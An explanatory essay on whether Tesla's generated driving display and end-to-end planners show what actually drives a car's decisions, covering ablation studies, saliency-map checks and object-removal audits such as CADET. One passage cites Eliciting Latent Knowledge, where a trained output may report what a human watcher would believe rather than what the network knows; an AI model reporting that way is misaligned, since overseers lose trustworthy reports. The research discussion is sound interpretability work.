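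The generator can also fill gaps with patterns that were common in its training data. If nearly every junction in that data has a continuous kerb, it may draw one where snow hides the real kerb. The driving model may have learned to leave extra room there because it can't locate the edge, and the clear kerb on the screen would hide that reason.

Mistakes can also carry over from one picture to the next. The newest features pull the generated street towards the real one, but how quickly depends on how much of the old picture survives the added noise. They therefore don't ensure that the two always match, although 钛媒体 argues that they do. If each batch removes half of the remaining mistake, about 6 percent is left after four batches, or 0.9 seconds. If each batch removes only a tenth, 66 percent is left after the same time, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 27 metres. Both rates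 are invented, but they show how a phantom object could stay in the picture after the features that caused it are gone. The driving model may have its own memory, but the picture's mistakes don't carry over into it.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They imagined a network that predicts what security cameras will show, and asked how to train an added output to report the information held in the network. The same training might instead produce an output that reports whatever a person watching the video would believe.

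### Shifting kerbs and drifting signs

Early users noticed faults. *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* (Anderson, 2026) reports that kerbs and lane markings "sometimes appear to morph and shift", and that the screen seems slower to respond to taps and swipes than the old one. 钛媒体 reports that the lettering on traffic signs drifts and warps as the car approaches, flickering slightly like early AI video.

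When the kerb shifts on the screen, a driver can't tell from the picture whether the car has lost track of it. The generator keeps redrawing the kerb from a noisy copy of the last picture, so it could produce that movement even when the features are steady. The movement could also come from the features themselves, and the driver should worry only in that case, because the driving model is receiving the same unsteady information.

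The lettering is just as hard to interpret. If the car slows for a 30 km/h limit while the sign on the screen is gibberish, the limit reached the driving model somehow, perhaps from a map. If the car doesn't slow, the encoder may have lost the number, or the driving model may have received it but not used it.

The reports of these faults are impressions from early drives. To measure the faults, testers would need recordings of streets whose contents they already knew, so they could count how often the picture omitted objects or showed objects that weren't there. This would test the display's accuracy, but not whether it faithfully shows what drives the car.

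### The arrow and the parking pins

Unlike the scenery around it, the blue arrow that floats above a junction shows an output of the driving system, as does the path line on older displays. The driver can check the arrow within seconds.

The arrow doesn't show why the car chose that plan, though. An arrow pointing to the left lane looks the same whether the car is following its route or avoiding a parked lorry.

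Near the destination, pins mark parking spaces, including the one the car intends to use. 新智元 says that drivers can tap another pin and the car will immediately change course. But Nedelea reports that on Sawyer Merritt's test drive, Merritt could see which space FSD had picked, but tapping another one did nothing. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and re-engage FSD, which then parked where he wanted. The failed tap may be just an early bug, and the pin still showed the car's plan correctly.

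Nedelea thought the parking manoeuvre made a good case for the new graphics because they give drivers a better idea of what is around the car and what it is about to do. Only the first benefit depends on the generated scenery. The same arrow and pins would have shown the car's plan equally well over Tesla's old grey boxes.

### Admirers, critics and imitators

Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games makes the Unreal Engine, responded that world models had left traditional game engines far behind, according to 新智元. That is high praise for the graphics. DaSilva (2026) was much less impressed. Her article for the car site Jalopnik, *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, opens by saying that Tesla loves a "dumb little party trick".

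Other companies quickly showed similar displays. On the afternoon of 25 November, the blogger 枫叶群舞Puzza (2026) posted *元戎RV真实上车效果全网首发，大模型路线引关注*, with what the blogger described as the first footage of a display by DeepRoute, a Chinese developer of driving software, running in a real car. The post added that DeepRoute had taken a different technical approach from Tesla, relying on large models. But that evening, in *元戎启行发布深圳街景渲染视频，特斯拉Reality View引热议* (2026), the same blogger discussed DeepRoute's rendered video of Shenzhen streets and was still looking forward to seeing such pictures in real cars. The two posts leave it unclear how close DeepRoute is to a working product.

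Two days later, 车评人小杜 (2026) reported in *小米汽车发布世界模型2.0实时渲染模型* that the carmaker Xiaomi had released a real-time rendering model that could support a display like Tesla's. The post praises the model's low delay but doesn't give a figure.

A company could create a closer link than Tesla's by connecting its generator to the later layers of the driving model, where the features have begun to turn into a decision. The picture might then lose the lights on the trees, which would suggest that it reflects what the driving model uses.

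## Does the planner use the objects the car can draw?

Information in a driving network's features is decodable if an added output can recover it, but a planner that receives the same features may not use that information. Several research groups have tested whether planners use it by removing the drawn objects, the training that teaches a network to draw them, or the camera images.

### A planner that gives the pedestrian no weight

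Suppose a shared encoder produces only two features for the street with the van. The feature v is 1 if a van narrows the lane and 0 otherwise. The feature p is 1 if a pedestrian stands at the kerb and 0 otherwise. The display uses both, drawing a van when v is 1 and a pedestrian when p is 1. The planner sets the car's speed in km/h:

speed = 40 − 15·v − 0·p

With a pedestrian and a van on the street, the screen shows both and the car slows to 25. Without the pedestrian, the figure disappears from the screen, but the car still slows to 25. With the van removed instead, the screen still draws the pedestrian correctly, but the car passes the pedestrian at 40.

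Training can produce a weight of zero without anyone choosing it. Suppose pedestrians and vans always appeared together in the training recordings. Then v and p are always equal, and three planners match the human drivers equally well: 40 − 15·v, 40 − 15·p, and 40 − 7.5·v − 7.5·p. On a street with a pedestrian and no van, they would drive at 40, 25 and 32.5 km/h respectively, but all three cars would show the same display.

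A real network has many thousands of features and combines them differently from scene to scene, so engineers can't look up a single weight for pedestrians. A planner might respond strongly to a pedestrian in the lane and not at all to one at the kerb. Engineers therefore have to ask whether the planner uses information about pedestrians in a particular decision, or on average over many decisions.

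### Switching off the drawn objects

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, removed the connections between UniAD's modules to find out which ones planning needed. In the resulting parallel design, a grid of overhead features feeds both the planner and separate modules that draw the map, track and forecast road users, and predict which space will be occupied. The planner receives the grid, a command such as "turn left" and, optionally, data on the car's own motion, but nothing from the other modules.

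Engineers can therefore switch those modules off while the car drives and turn them on only for purposes such as safety checks or "user display". With the modules off, the system ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, and its plans stayed the same.

The modules did matter during training. Weng and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, by comparing each plan with the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The testing was open-loop, meaning the model's plan never affected what happened next. When they left road-user forecasting out of training, the plans' average distance from the human path grew from 0.57 to 0.86 metres. The share of planned positions that collided with recorded traffic rose from 0.20 to 0.60 percent, and the off-road rate rose from 0.32 to 4.05 percent. Leaving out the occupancy module worsened the results about as much. Leaving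 out the map module didn't increase the distance or the collisions, but it more than doubled the off-road rate.

Learning to draw objects can improve driving even if the planner never uses the drawings. Training on the drawing tasks adjusts the shared encoder so that its features locate cyclists and kerbs better, and the planner can use those features. If driving improves, that is good evidence that the planner uses something the drawing tasks added. This could be information about cyclists, or a better estimate of distance or free space that the network learned from training to draw cyclists.

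The same experiments suggest that the planner might be less accurate if it had to rely on the drawn objects. Without the grid, and given only the command, the planner had an average error of 4.66 metres. Giving it the predicted boxes for road users cut the error to 1.10 metres. Giving it the queries behind those boxes cut the error to 0.54 metres, almost the same as with the grid. A screen showing the boxes would have shown everything the box-based planner was given about other road users, but that planner's error was about twice that of the query-based one. This supports Elluswamy's argument that object lists lose information a planner needs.

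### Planning without learning to draw

More recent results suggest that a planner can do well without any drawing tasks. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained the planner TransFuser with and without perception supervision, meaning labelled examples that teach it to draw an overhead map and detect other road users. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the car following its plan for a few seconds and scores it on measures such as collisions, progress and staying on the road. TransFuser scored 83.6 with this supervision and 82.6 without it. Human drivers scored 97.9.

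The group then added its own method, which trains the planner's features to resemble those of a large vision model that other researchers had trained on general images. With the best of five vision models, TransFuser scored 89.3 with the drawing tasks and 89.1 without them. With the worst, it scored 88.8 and 86.4, so the drawing tasks mainly made up for a less suitable vision model. A different planner, trained with the method and no drawing tasks, scored 92.3, higher than any published system in the comparison.

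A planner trained this way doesn't produce boxes to display, but it may still respond to cars and pedestrians. If the company wanted a display, it could train a head to draw objects from the learned features after the planner was trained. The head might be very accurate, but the planner's training would not have used the objects it draws.

The drawings and the plans tended to improve together. Adding the method with one of the vision models raised the accuracy of TransFuser's overhead map, measured by overlap with the true map, from 36.4 to 39.1, and raised its driving score from 83.6 to 89.0. With an untrained vision model instead, both scores fell below their original values. An engineer comparing two versions of a network could therefore take better drawings as a hopeful sign. But both outputs depend on the same features, so they can improve together without the planner using any particular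 object in the picture.

### When the car's own speed predicts its path

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of accurate drawings with little influence on the plan. "Ego status" means data on the car's own motion, such as its speed, acceleration and rate of turning. Li, Yu and colleagues tested VAD, an end-to-end system whose planner has access to the internal queries behind the drawings of other road users and the map.

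In the first test, researchers replaced every camera image with a blank one. VAD's scores for object detection and mapping fell to 0, from 45.5 and 47.0 respectively. Its plans hardly changed, with their average distance from the human driver's path rising from 0.37 to 0.46 metres.

Then they restored the images and changed only the speed they gave VAD as input. Halving the speed didn't change either perception score, but it raised the average error to 3.19 metres. When they set the speed to 100 metres per second, VAD planned paths hundreds of metres long. A screen showing the objects VAD detected would have looked normal throughout.

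Much of this is due to the recordings. In 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data the car is driving straight ahead, and its motion usually changes little over the next three seconds. The group trained a small network that received the car's motion and a driving command but no images. Its average error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's. The car's speed also reflects the traffic, because the human driver who set it was looking at the road. If the driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, a network can predict more braking without detecting anyone.

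The images did have some influence. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33 to 0.54 percent, and its planned paths crossed kerbs more often. An average over mostly straight driving can hide a large effect in the few scenes where the planner must respond to something. Weng and colleagues looked separately at moments when the car was commanded to turn or change lanes. A camera-free network called AD-MLP had a collision rate of 0.94 percent at those moments, against 0.14 percent for PARA-Drive, though the two were almost level over the whole test. Weng's group concluded that open-loop tests are still informative if researchers choose the scenes and measures well.

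A low average error is little help with a single braking decision. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) gives this as the reason to measure directly how much a planner relies on what is in the scene.

### What closed-loop tests added

In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own actions. Guan and colleagues explain that a model that strays from what human drivers did can end up in situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors. A model that has only learned to continue the current motion should soon run into this problem.

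*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes, each built around one difficult situation. AD-MLP, which doesn't use cameras, completed none of them successfully. The larger version of UniAD, which does, completed 16 percent, and the best system in the comparison completed 35 percent. Driving these routes takes information about the surroundings, although a success rate doesn't show which objects a planner used.

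On some benchmarks that simulate only a few seconds, a planner can score well without seeing the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a strong camera-based planner's view of the scene with features saved from earlier drives through the same place. These features contained the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually was, but nothing about the traffic there now. On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner scored 91.1 with the saved features, compared with 93.7 for the original with working cameras. With neither cameras nor saved features, it scored 72.9.

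The memory-based planner drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was often dense. It still received the car's speed and acceleration, and when it stopped at a red light, the car had usually begun braking before the test started. Performance dropped much more on Bench2Drive.

This shows that a planner could get nearly the same NAVSIM score without responding to traffic, so a high score can't establish that it does respond. The original planner may still respond to traffic when its cameras work. The one-point difference that perception supervision made to TransFuser is hard to interpret for the same reason. That supervision might have made the planner respond much better to pedestrians without changing the score much.

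The scoring can also go wrong. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where NAVSIM's rules ranked a "blind" test planner highest, because the scorer doesn't penalize some failures when the reference drive fails too. Longer closed-loop tests also allow shortcuts. Many simulated cars receive target points along their route, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites earlier findings that models learn to steer towards the next point. Such a car can follow a bend and draw the lane lines correctly on its screen even though the lines have little effect on its steering.

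### Removing modules from a driving car

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, ran module-removal tests like PARA-Drive's, but in closed loop. They connected UniAD's planner directly to the queries of several perception modules, then removed different combinations of modules. Their simulator kept running while the model computed, so a slow model acted on old information. The table gives the driving score, which combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for violations.

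| Modules removed from UniAD | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.69 |
| Occupancy | 35.89 |
| Road-user forecasting | 28.81 |
| Occupancy and forecasting | 17.24 |

Removing UniAD's occupancy module improved the driving, at least partly because the car could react faster. When the module predicted a possible collision, it triggered a path adjustment that took more than 150 milliseconds, at the moment the car had the least time to spare. A module can therefore make the driving worse even when it supplies correct information that the planner uses.

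Removing forecasting alone lowered the score by less than two points, but removing both forecasting and occupancy lowered it by more than thirteen. This is most likely because each module can partly replace the other, since both describe where other road users will be. PARA-Drive had also found the two partly redundant when modules feed into one another. A tester who removed only the forecasts would have underestimated how much the planner depends on information about other road users' movements.

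VAD had less other information to plan from. Removing its map module cut its driving score from 31.92 to 21.53, and removing its forecasting module cut it to 19.65. These drops are evidence that planners use the objects the car can draw, at least in systems whose planners receive the queries behind those objects. But removing a whole module is a crude test because it takes away information about every road user at once. If engineers don't retrain the planner afterwards, it may also fail because its input is unlike anything in its training.

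### Driving better with less information

Sometimes a planner uses too much of the information in its features. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, built on PARA-Drive's design, with an object detector and a planner sharing an overhead grid of 100 by 100 cells. They hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side from the planner's wide view of the scene and merged the remaining cells into 25 by 15 larger patches. The planner's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36 to 57 percent, while its open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

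Hiding the outer cells during the test, without retraining the planner, was enough to raise the success rate to 41 percent. So the original planner had been using something in those cells that made its driving worse. The researchers suspect that it had memorised visual landmarks that happened to accompany certain actions in the training data. A fine grid helps a detector place a car precisely, but it also gives the planner more irrelevant details to rely on.

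They also plotted which parts of the grid received most of the planner's attention. In one scene, the planner gave strong attention to a traffic light, but the car still ran the red. A display that highlighted whatever received the most attention would have presented the light as a reason for the car's behaviour.

Even their best model, which completed 73 percent of the routes, ran red lights in 19 percent of its failed runs. In one example, it waited while pedestrians crossed and then set off against a red light. The researchers think it may have mistaken a coincidence for a cause. For instance, it could have learned to go when the crossing clears, because the light often changes at about the same time. An accurate screen would show the red light and the people crossing, and a passenger would probably conclude that the car was waiting for both.

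### Checking the plan against the drawn map

In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) tested more directly whether a planner failed to use information the car could draw. They used a camera-only version of TransFuser that produces a plan and an overhead map from the same features. In simulation, the car sometimes kept driving where a human driver had stopped behind another vehicle. In 103 of 3,625 five-second scenes, it left the road or caused a collision.

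The group left the network as it was and added simple rules that compared its plan with its own map. If the map showed a vehicle close ahead, the rules shortened the plan so that the car stopped behind it. They also kept the plan on the mapped road and held a stationary car in place until the vehicle ahead moved off. The number of scenes with an incident fell to 90. So in at least some scenes, the map contained information that could have prevented the incident, but the network hadn't used it enough in its original plan. The rules also made the car more hesitant, and its average score fell slightly because it made less progress.

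Most of the failures had a different cause. The car crossed the edge of the road by a few tens of centimetres where the map still showed road. A display based on that map would have wrongly shown the planned path staying on the road.

Shu and colleagues then trained a new final stage for the planner, using the true road edges as labels and leaving the shared features unchanged. This cut the number of scenes with incidents to 57, and a later version cut it to 45. The features may have contained information about the road edge that neither the drawn map nor the original plan used. Or the new stage may have learned to stay a little farther from any edge.

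### Designs that bring objects into the plan

Engineers can also build the planner so that it has to look up what lies along its path. VeteranAD, the system in *Perception in Plan*, starts from 20 typical paths. At each future point on a path, it gathers information from the camera features and the overhead grid around that point. It also calculates the distance from the point to each nearby vehicle's predicted box, and combines these distances with the vehicles' features. It then adjusts the point and moves on to the next.

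In this design, the planner takes the position of each drawn vehicle as input. If a tester moves a vehicle's box, the planner's input changes, which isn't true of PARA-Drive. Drawing the same boxes on the screen would therefore show the driver something the planner receives.

The ablations support VeteranAD's design. The full system scored 90.2 on NAVSIM. The score fell to 87.5 when the researchers replaced the lookup around each point with ordinary attention over the whole scene, and to 88.6 when the system planned all the points at once instead of one after another. Removing the planner's attention to other vehicles lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing its attention to the overhead grid lowered it by 1.1.

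These modest drops have two possible explanations. The planner may need information about other vehicles but also get it from the grid and camera features, so removing one source does little harm. Or the test may not require much response to other vehicles. The memory-based planner scored 91.1 on the same benchmark with no information about current traffic, more than VeteranAD scored with its cameras working.

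VeteranAD also completed 34 percent of the Bench2Drive routes, about twice as many as UniAD. Since the two systems differ in many ways, that comparison can't show how much of the gain came from tying perception to planning. The ablations show that tying them together helps on average. To check whether a particular vehicle on the screen caused a particular slowdown, a tester would still have to change that vehicle.

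### Two fatal crashes after detection

Records from the cars in two well-known crashes provided evidence of what each car had detected. Neither car ran a current end-to-end model, so we can't infer from these crashes how often such models fail to use objects they can draw.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly switched its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

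Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement. It then predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane, never that she would walk across the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that she would be in the car's lane and that steering would not be enough. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop false alarms from causing hard braking, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone.

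A screen drawing the car's object list could have shown something in roughly the right place for five seconds. The planner also received that object, since it planned a path around it. The failure came from a wrong prediction of where the woman would go, followed by the programmed delay. Investigators could establish this because the modular system had recorded its classifications and predictions in human-readable form.

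Benavides v. Tesla concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The plaintiffs argued that data recovered from the car showed it had detected the obstacles ahead, but that it neither braked nor warned the driver in time. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

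The plaintiffs argued that the car had the information and failed to act on it. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot on the accelerator overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A record of what the car detected can't show whether the software would have braked if he had lifted his foot. To find out, engineers would have to replay the same approach with the accelerator released and everything else unchanged.

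## How can one test which objects or pixels drove a decision?

A tester can find out whether a van or a pedestrian slowed the car on a particular street by removing each in turn and running the network again. But many researchers began with a quicker method, highlighting the pixels that seem to affect the decision.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a camera image with bright colours over the parts that supposedly influenced the network's output. The simplest kind uses each pixel's gradient, which is how much the output, such as the planned speed, would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Software can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

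For the simple planner with speed = 40 − 15·v − 0·p, the gradient is −15 for the van and 0 for the pedestrian, so the map would correctly colour only the van. But suppose a planner reduces the speed by 15·min(1, 2s), where s is the strength of the evidence for a van, from 0 to 1. When the van is in plain view and s is 1, a slight change in s does not change the speed. The gradient is therefore 0 and the map does not colour the van, even though the van is the only reason the car slows.

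A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image x:

contribution_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

S is the output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is −30 until s reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the total is −15, the van's full effect. But the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black car gets no colour, because x_i − b_i is zero.

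Researchers still use this method on driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares heat maps from two versions of a model and finds that one map has extra colour around a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left. It concludes only that this "may indicate" an additional cue, and a gradient map can't support a much stronger conclusion.

### A heat map in the test car

In 2017, Nvidia's engineers displayed a heat map on a monitor inside their test car, partly to build trust that the system was responding to the right things. The car's network, PilotNet, steered using a single front camera. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engineers built the map from activations, the numbers that measure how strongly each layer of the network responds to each part of the image. They averaged the activations in each layer, enlarged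 the top layer's grid to match the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the original image.

The map highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On a road without lane lines, it highlighted the parked cars along the edge. But a layer can respond to something that has no effect on the steering, so the group also tested whether the highlighted areas affected it. In 200 images, they shifted the highlighted areas sideways and left the rest in place. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background.

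This is good evidence that the highlighted areas together controlled the steering. But the engineers widened the areas by 30 pixels and shifted them all at once, so some of the highlighted cars may have had no effect.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested highlighted areas one at a time. Their network divides the image into 200 cells and calculates an attention weight for each:

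α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the network's score for cell i, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's features by its weight before computing the steering, and the heat map is the weights laid over the image.

A high weight lets a cell's information through to the next step, but the next step may not use it. Kim and Canny give the example of bushes where road signs often stand. The network has to attend to the bushes to find out that there is no sign. So the researchers grouped the high-weight cells into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image, and checked whether the steering predictions got worse. If they did not, the researchers counted the blob as spurious and removed it from the map. On two sets of recordings, 62 and 58 percent of the blobs were spurious.

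### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They used networks that classify images, such as photographs of birds. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the top down, and redrew the map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change completely.

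The plain gradient maps changed as the researchers randomised the model's layers, as did those from a method called GradCAM. Two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map throughout. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative contributions disappeared almost immediately, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised.

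The group also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise the answers. Some methods again produced plausible-looking maps. An edge detector, which traces outlines and involves no trained network, produced very similar pictures. This is a particular problem for driving, because tracing outlines would highlight the vehicles, kerbs and lane markings that a driver expects to see.

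A later critique, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), shows that the test's results depend on the task. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, Guided BackProp passed the randomisation test, as plain gradients did. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere, and passing it is only weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong car.

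### Checking attention against removal

Attention maps remain popular in driving research, although *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) found that adding plain attention to a driving network gave "vague and verbose" maps. Renz, Chitta and Mercea (2022) were more optimistic in *PlanT*. Their planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images, and they reported that it can focus on the most relevant object, even a distant one.

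Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested that idea on the planner's successor, PlanT 2.0. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured how much the planned speed and path changed. An object's relevance was

R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, average change in path / 1.5 m)

and the object counted as relevant if R was above 1. The two margins come from a separate test, in which merely listing the same objects in a different order changed the plan. In 99 percent of cases, those changes were smaller than the margins. This makes the test cautious, because an object that slows the car by 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) doesn't count.

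Attention tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead whether or not it mattered, which helps explain why, on a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, it found that object 98.3 percent of the time. When two objects mattered, it found only about 48 percent of them. Even at its most selective setting, only about a fifth to a half of the objects it picked were relevant. In one junction scene, it picked a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planner's path.

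Attention sometimes matches influence. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), 12.89 percent of a planner's attention went to the strip of road along its route, which made up only 2.19 percent of the grid. When the researchers replaced selected features with average ones from the same camera and recalculated the path, they found that the planner depended on a small number of places along the route. But they tested stretches of road, and a driver wants to know which vehicle or person on the road mattered.

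Another approach is to build the heat map by removing parts of the image. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the images from six cameras into small regions and searches for those that matter to the planned path. The path should stay close to the original if the planner receives only these regions, and change a lot if they are missing. To test the finished maps, the researchers deleted regions from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and measured how quickly the original plan broke down. Lower scores are better on this test, and on UniAD their maps scored 0.154, against 0.340 for maps made by masking regions at random.

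Each map takes about three minutes to compute on the fastest of the three planners tested and about 21 minutes on UniAD. That is fast enough for an engineer investigating why a car braked strangely, but too slow for a live display in the car.

### Braking for the brake light

Removing objects is especially important because networks that learn by imitation can learn the wrong cause of a driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera behind the driver's seat. The camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly predicts braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. The network matches the recordings well but fails on the road, because the light only comes on once someone has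 braked.

A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrian in the road, and it drives well. A network that also sees the dashboard drives worse, despite having more information.

The brake light is a thought experiment. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used simulated control tasks and Atari games, and added the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last move. Networks with this extra information predicted the expert's moves in recorded games at least as well as networks without it, but they played worse or needed many more recordings to play equally well.

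The group cited earlier driving results from a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than a network without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases of this problem, such as a network that learns from its speed input that a stopped car stays stopped. It describes such problems as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

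The network with the dashboard view could use an auxiliary head to draw the pedestrian perfectly while its decision depended on a light coming on. To discover this, a tester would cover the light in the image and run the network again.

### CADET's audit of a trained planner

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, have turned object removal into an audit of finished planners. The group, which includes researchers at the carmaker Geely's research institute, wanted to find objects that influence a plan but have no good reason to. The audit doesn't retrain the planner. It measures the planner's reliance on object i by removing that object's entry and recalculating the path:

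r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f_without_i(Q, e)‖

Q is the planner's set of entries for detected objects, e is the car's own motion, and f is the planned path. The double bars stand for the distance between the two paths. Dividing r_i by the largest r value in the scene gives the object's influence, I_i, between 0 and 1.

Influence alone can't separate good reasons from bad ones, since a planner may react just as strongly to a mailbox as to the car in front. Statistics from the recordings may not help either. If people always happened to brake near mailboxes, the mailbox would look like a cause in every recording. CADET therefore brings in a separate score for whether the object could physically matter:

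ρ_i = c_i · max(π_i, τ_i) · ω_i

Here c is how confident the detector is, π is how far the object and its predicted movement overlap with the car's path, and τ is the urgency, which rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The audit score is then

score_i = I_i · (1 − ρ_i)

A gate sets the score to zero if ρ is 0.6 or more, which protects plausible causes. CADET flags any object that scores above 0.5. (The full formula also raises the score of objects whose influence varies with weather or time of day, but this has no effect when auditing single frames.) The values in this example are invented:

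| Object | Influence | ρ | Influence × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | Gate sets the score to 0 |
| Roadside object | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 | Flagged |
| Distant tree | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not flagged |

The car ahead influences the planner most, as it should. The tree can't matter physically, and the planner isn't relying on it. Only the roadside object has a lot of influence without a good reason.

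A tester needs only the influence values to check whether a display is faithful. If the roadside object changed the plan, a faithful screen would highlight it. A screen that chose its highlights using something like ρ would highlight the car ahead and leave the roadside object grey. This display would look sensible but hide the fault that CADET is meant to find.

### What the audit found

Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that they had deliberately given two bad habits. It braked for mailboxes in all weathers and for billboards when it was sunny. CADET's flags were correct 95 percent of the time (its precision), and it found 89 percent of the objects it should have flagged (its recall). F1 combines these two numbers:

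F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CADET had an F1 score of 0.92. The next-best method that needs no retraining, which flags objects on influence alone, scored 0.50 because it also flagged many genuine causes. The artificial scenes suited CADET, though, because the planted shortcuts were mostly objects beside the road, and position relative to the car's path is a large part of ρ. On a planner that relied less on shortcuts, CADET's F1 score fell to 0.61.

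They then audited SparseDrive, a public research planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, objects that could plausibly matter had 9.5 times as much influence as those that couldn't. But on a relative scale, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan by an average of 0.048, about as much as an average genuine cause (0.046).

The second result is evidence that irrelevant objects sometimes have a real effect, but the comparison exaggerates that effect. Each frame had about 50 entries, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small values is usually well above their average. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object in each frame with the most influential genuine cause.

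When the researchers suppressed the flagged objects, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08 percent. They concluded that standard scores barely reflect what a planner relies on. This fits the earlier finding that a planner could score well on nuScenes with blank camera images.

### A test that can't fail

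Guo and colleagues also wanted to show that suppressing the flagged objects made plans more stable. They could not show this just by deleting every object that ρ rates as irrelevant and checking whether the plan stays the same. A method that has already suppressed all of those objects would get a perfect score of 1.00 even if ρ were wrong, because deleting them again changes nothing.

They replaced this with two better tests for the artificial scenes. In the first, they deleted objects they had placed well clear of the road, so they didn't need ρ to choose them. In the second, they added a new irrelevant object and ran the whole process again. CADET's suppression raised stability in the second test from 0.82 to 0.97. Suppressing everything with a low ρ raised it to 0.99, but only by discarding 67 percent of all objects, compared with CADET's 13 percent.

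A carmaker testing its own display could make the same mistake. If it used the same rule to choose which objects to highlight and to decide which objects mattered, the two sets would always match.

### What removing entries can miss

CADET can remove only objects that perception has detected, so it has no entry to delete for a puddle, a shadow or a light on the dashboard. It also requires a planner that relies on a separate entry for each object. That rules out PARA-Drive and makes the results for UniAD incomplete, because a deleted van would remain in the overhead grid.

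On SparseDrive, the researchers removed an object by setting its features to zero. The planner may never have received such input in training, so the plan might change because the input is unusual rather than because the object is missing. Using average features instead of zeros makes this less likely, and *VLG-Drive* also replaced random areas of the same size for comparison. If replacing random areas changes the path just as much, the result is weak evidence that the object drove the decision.

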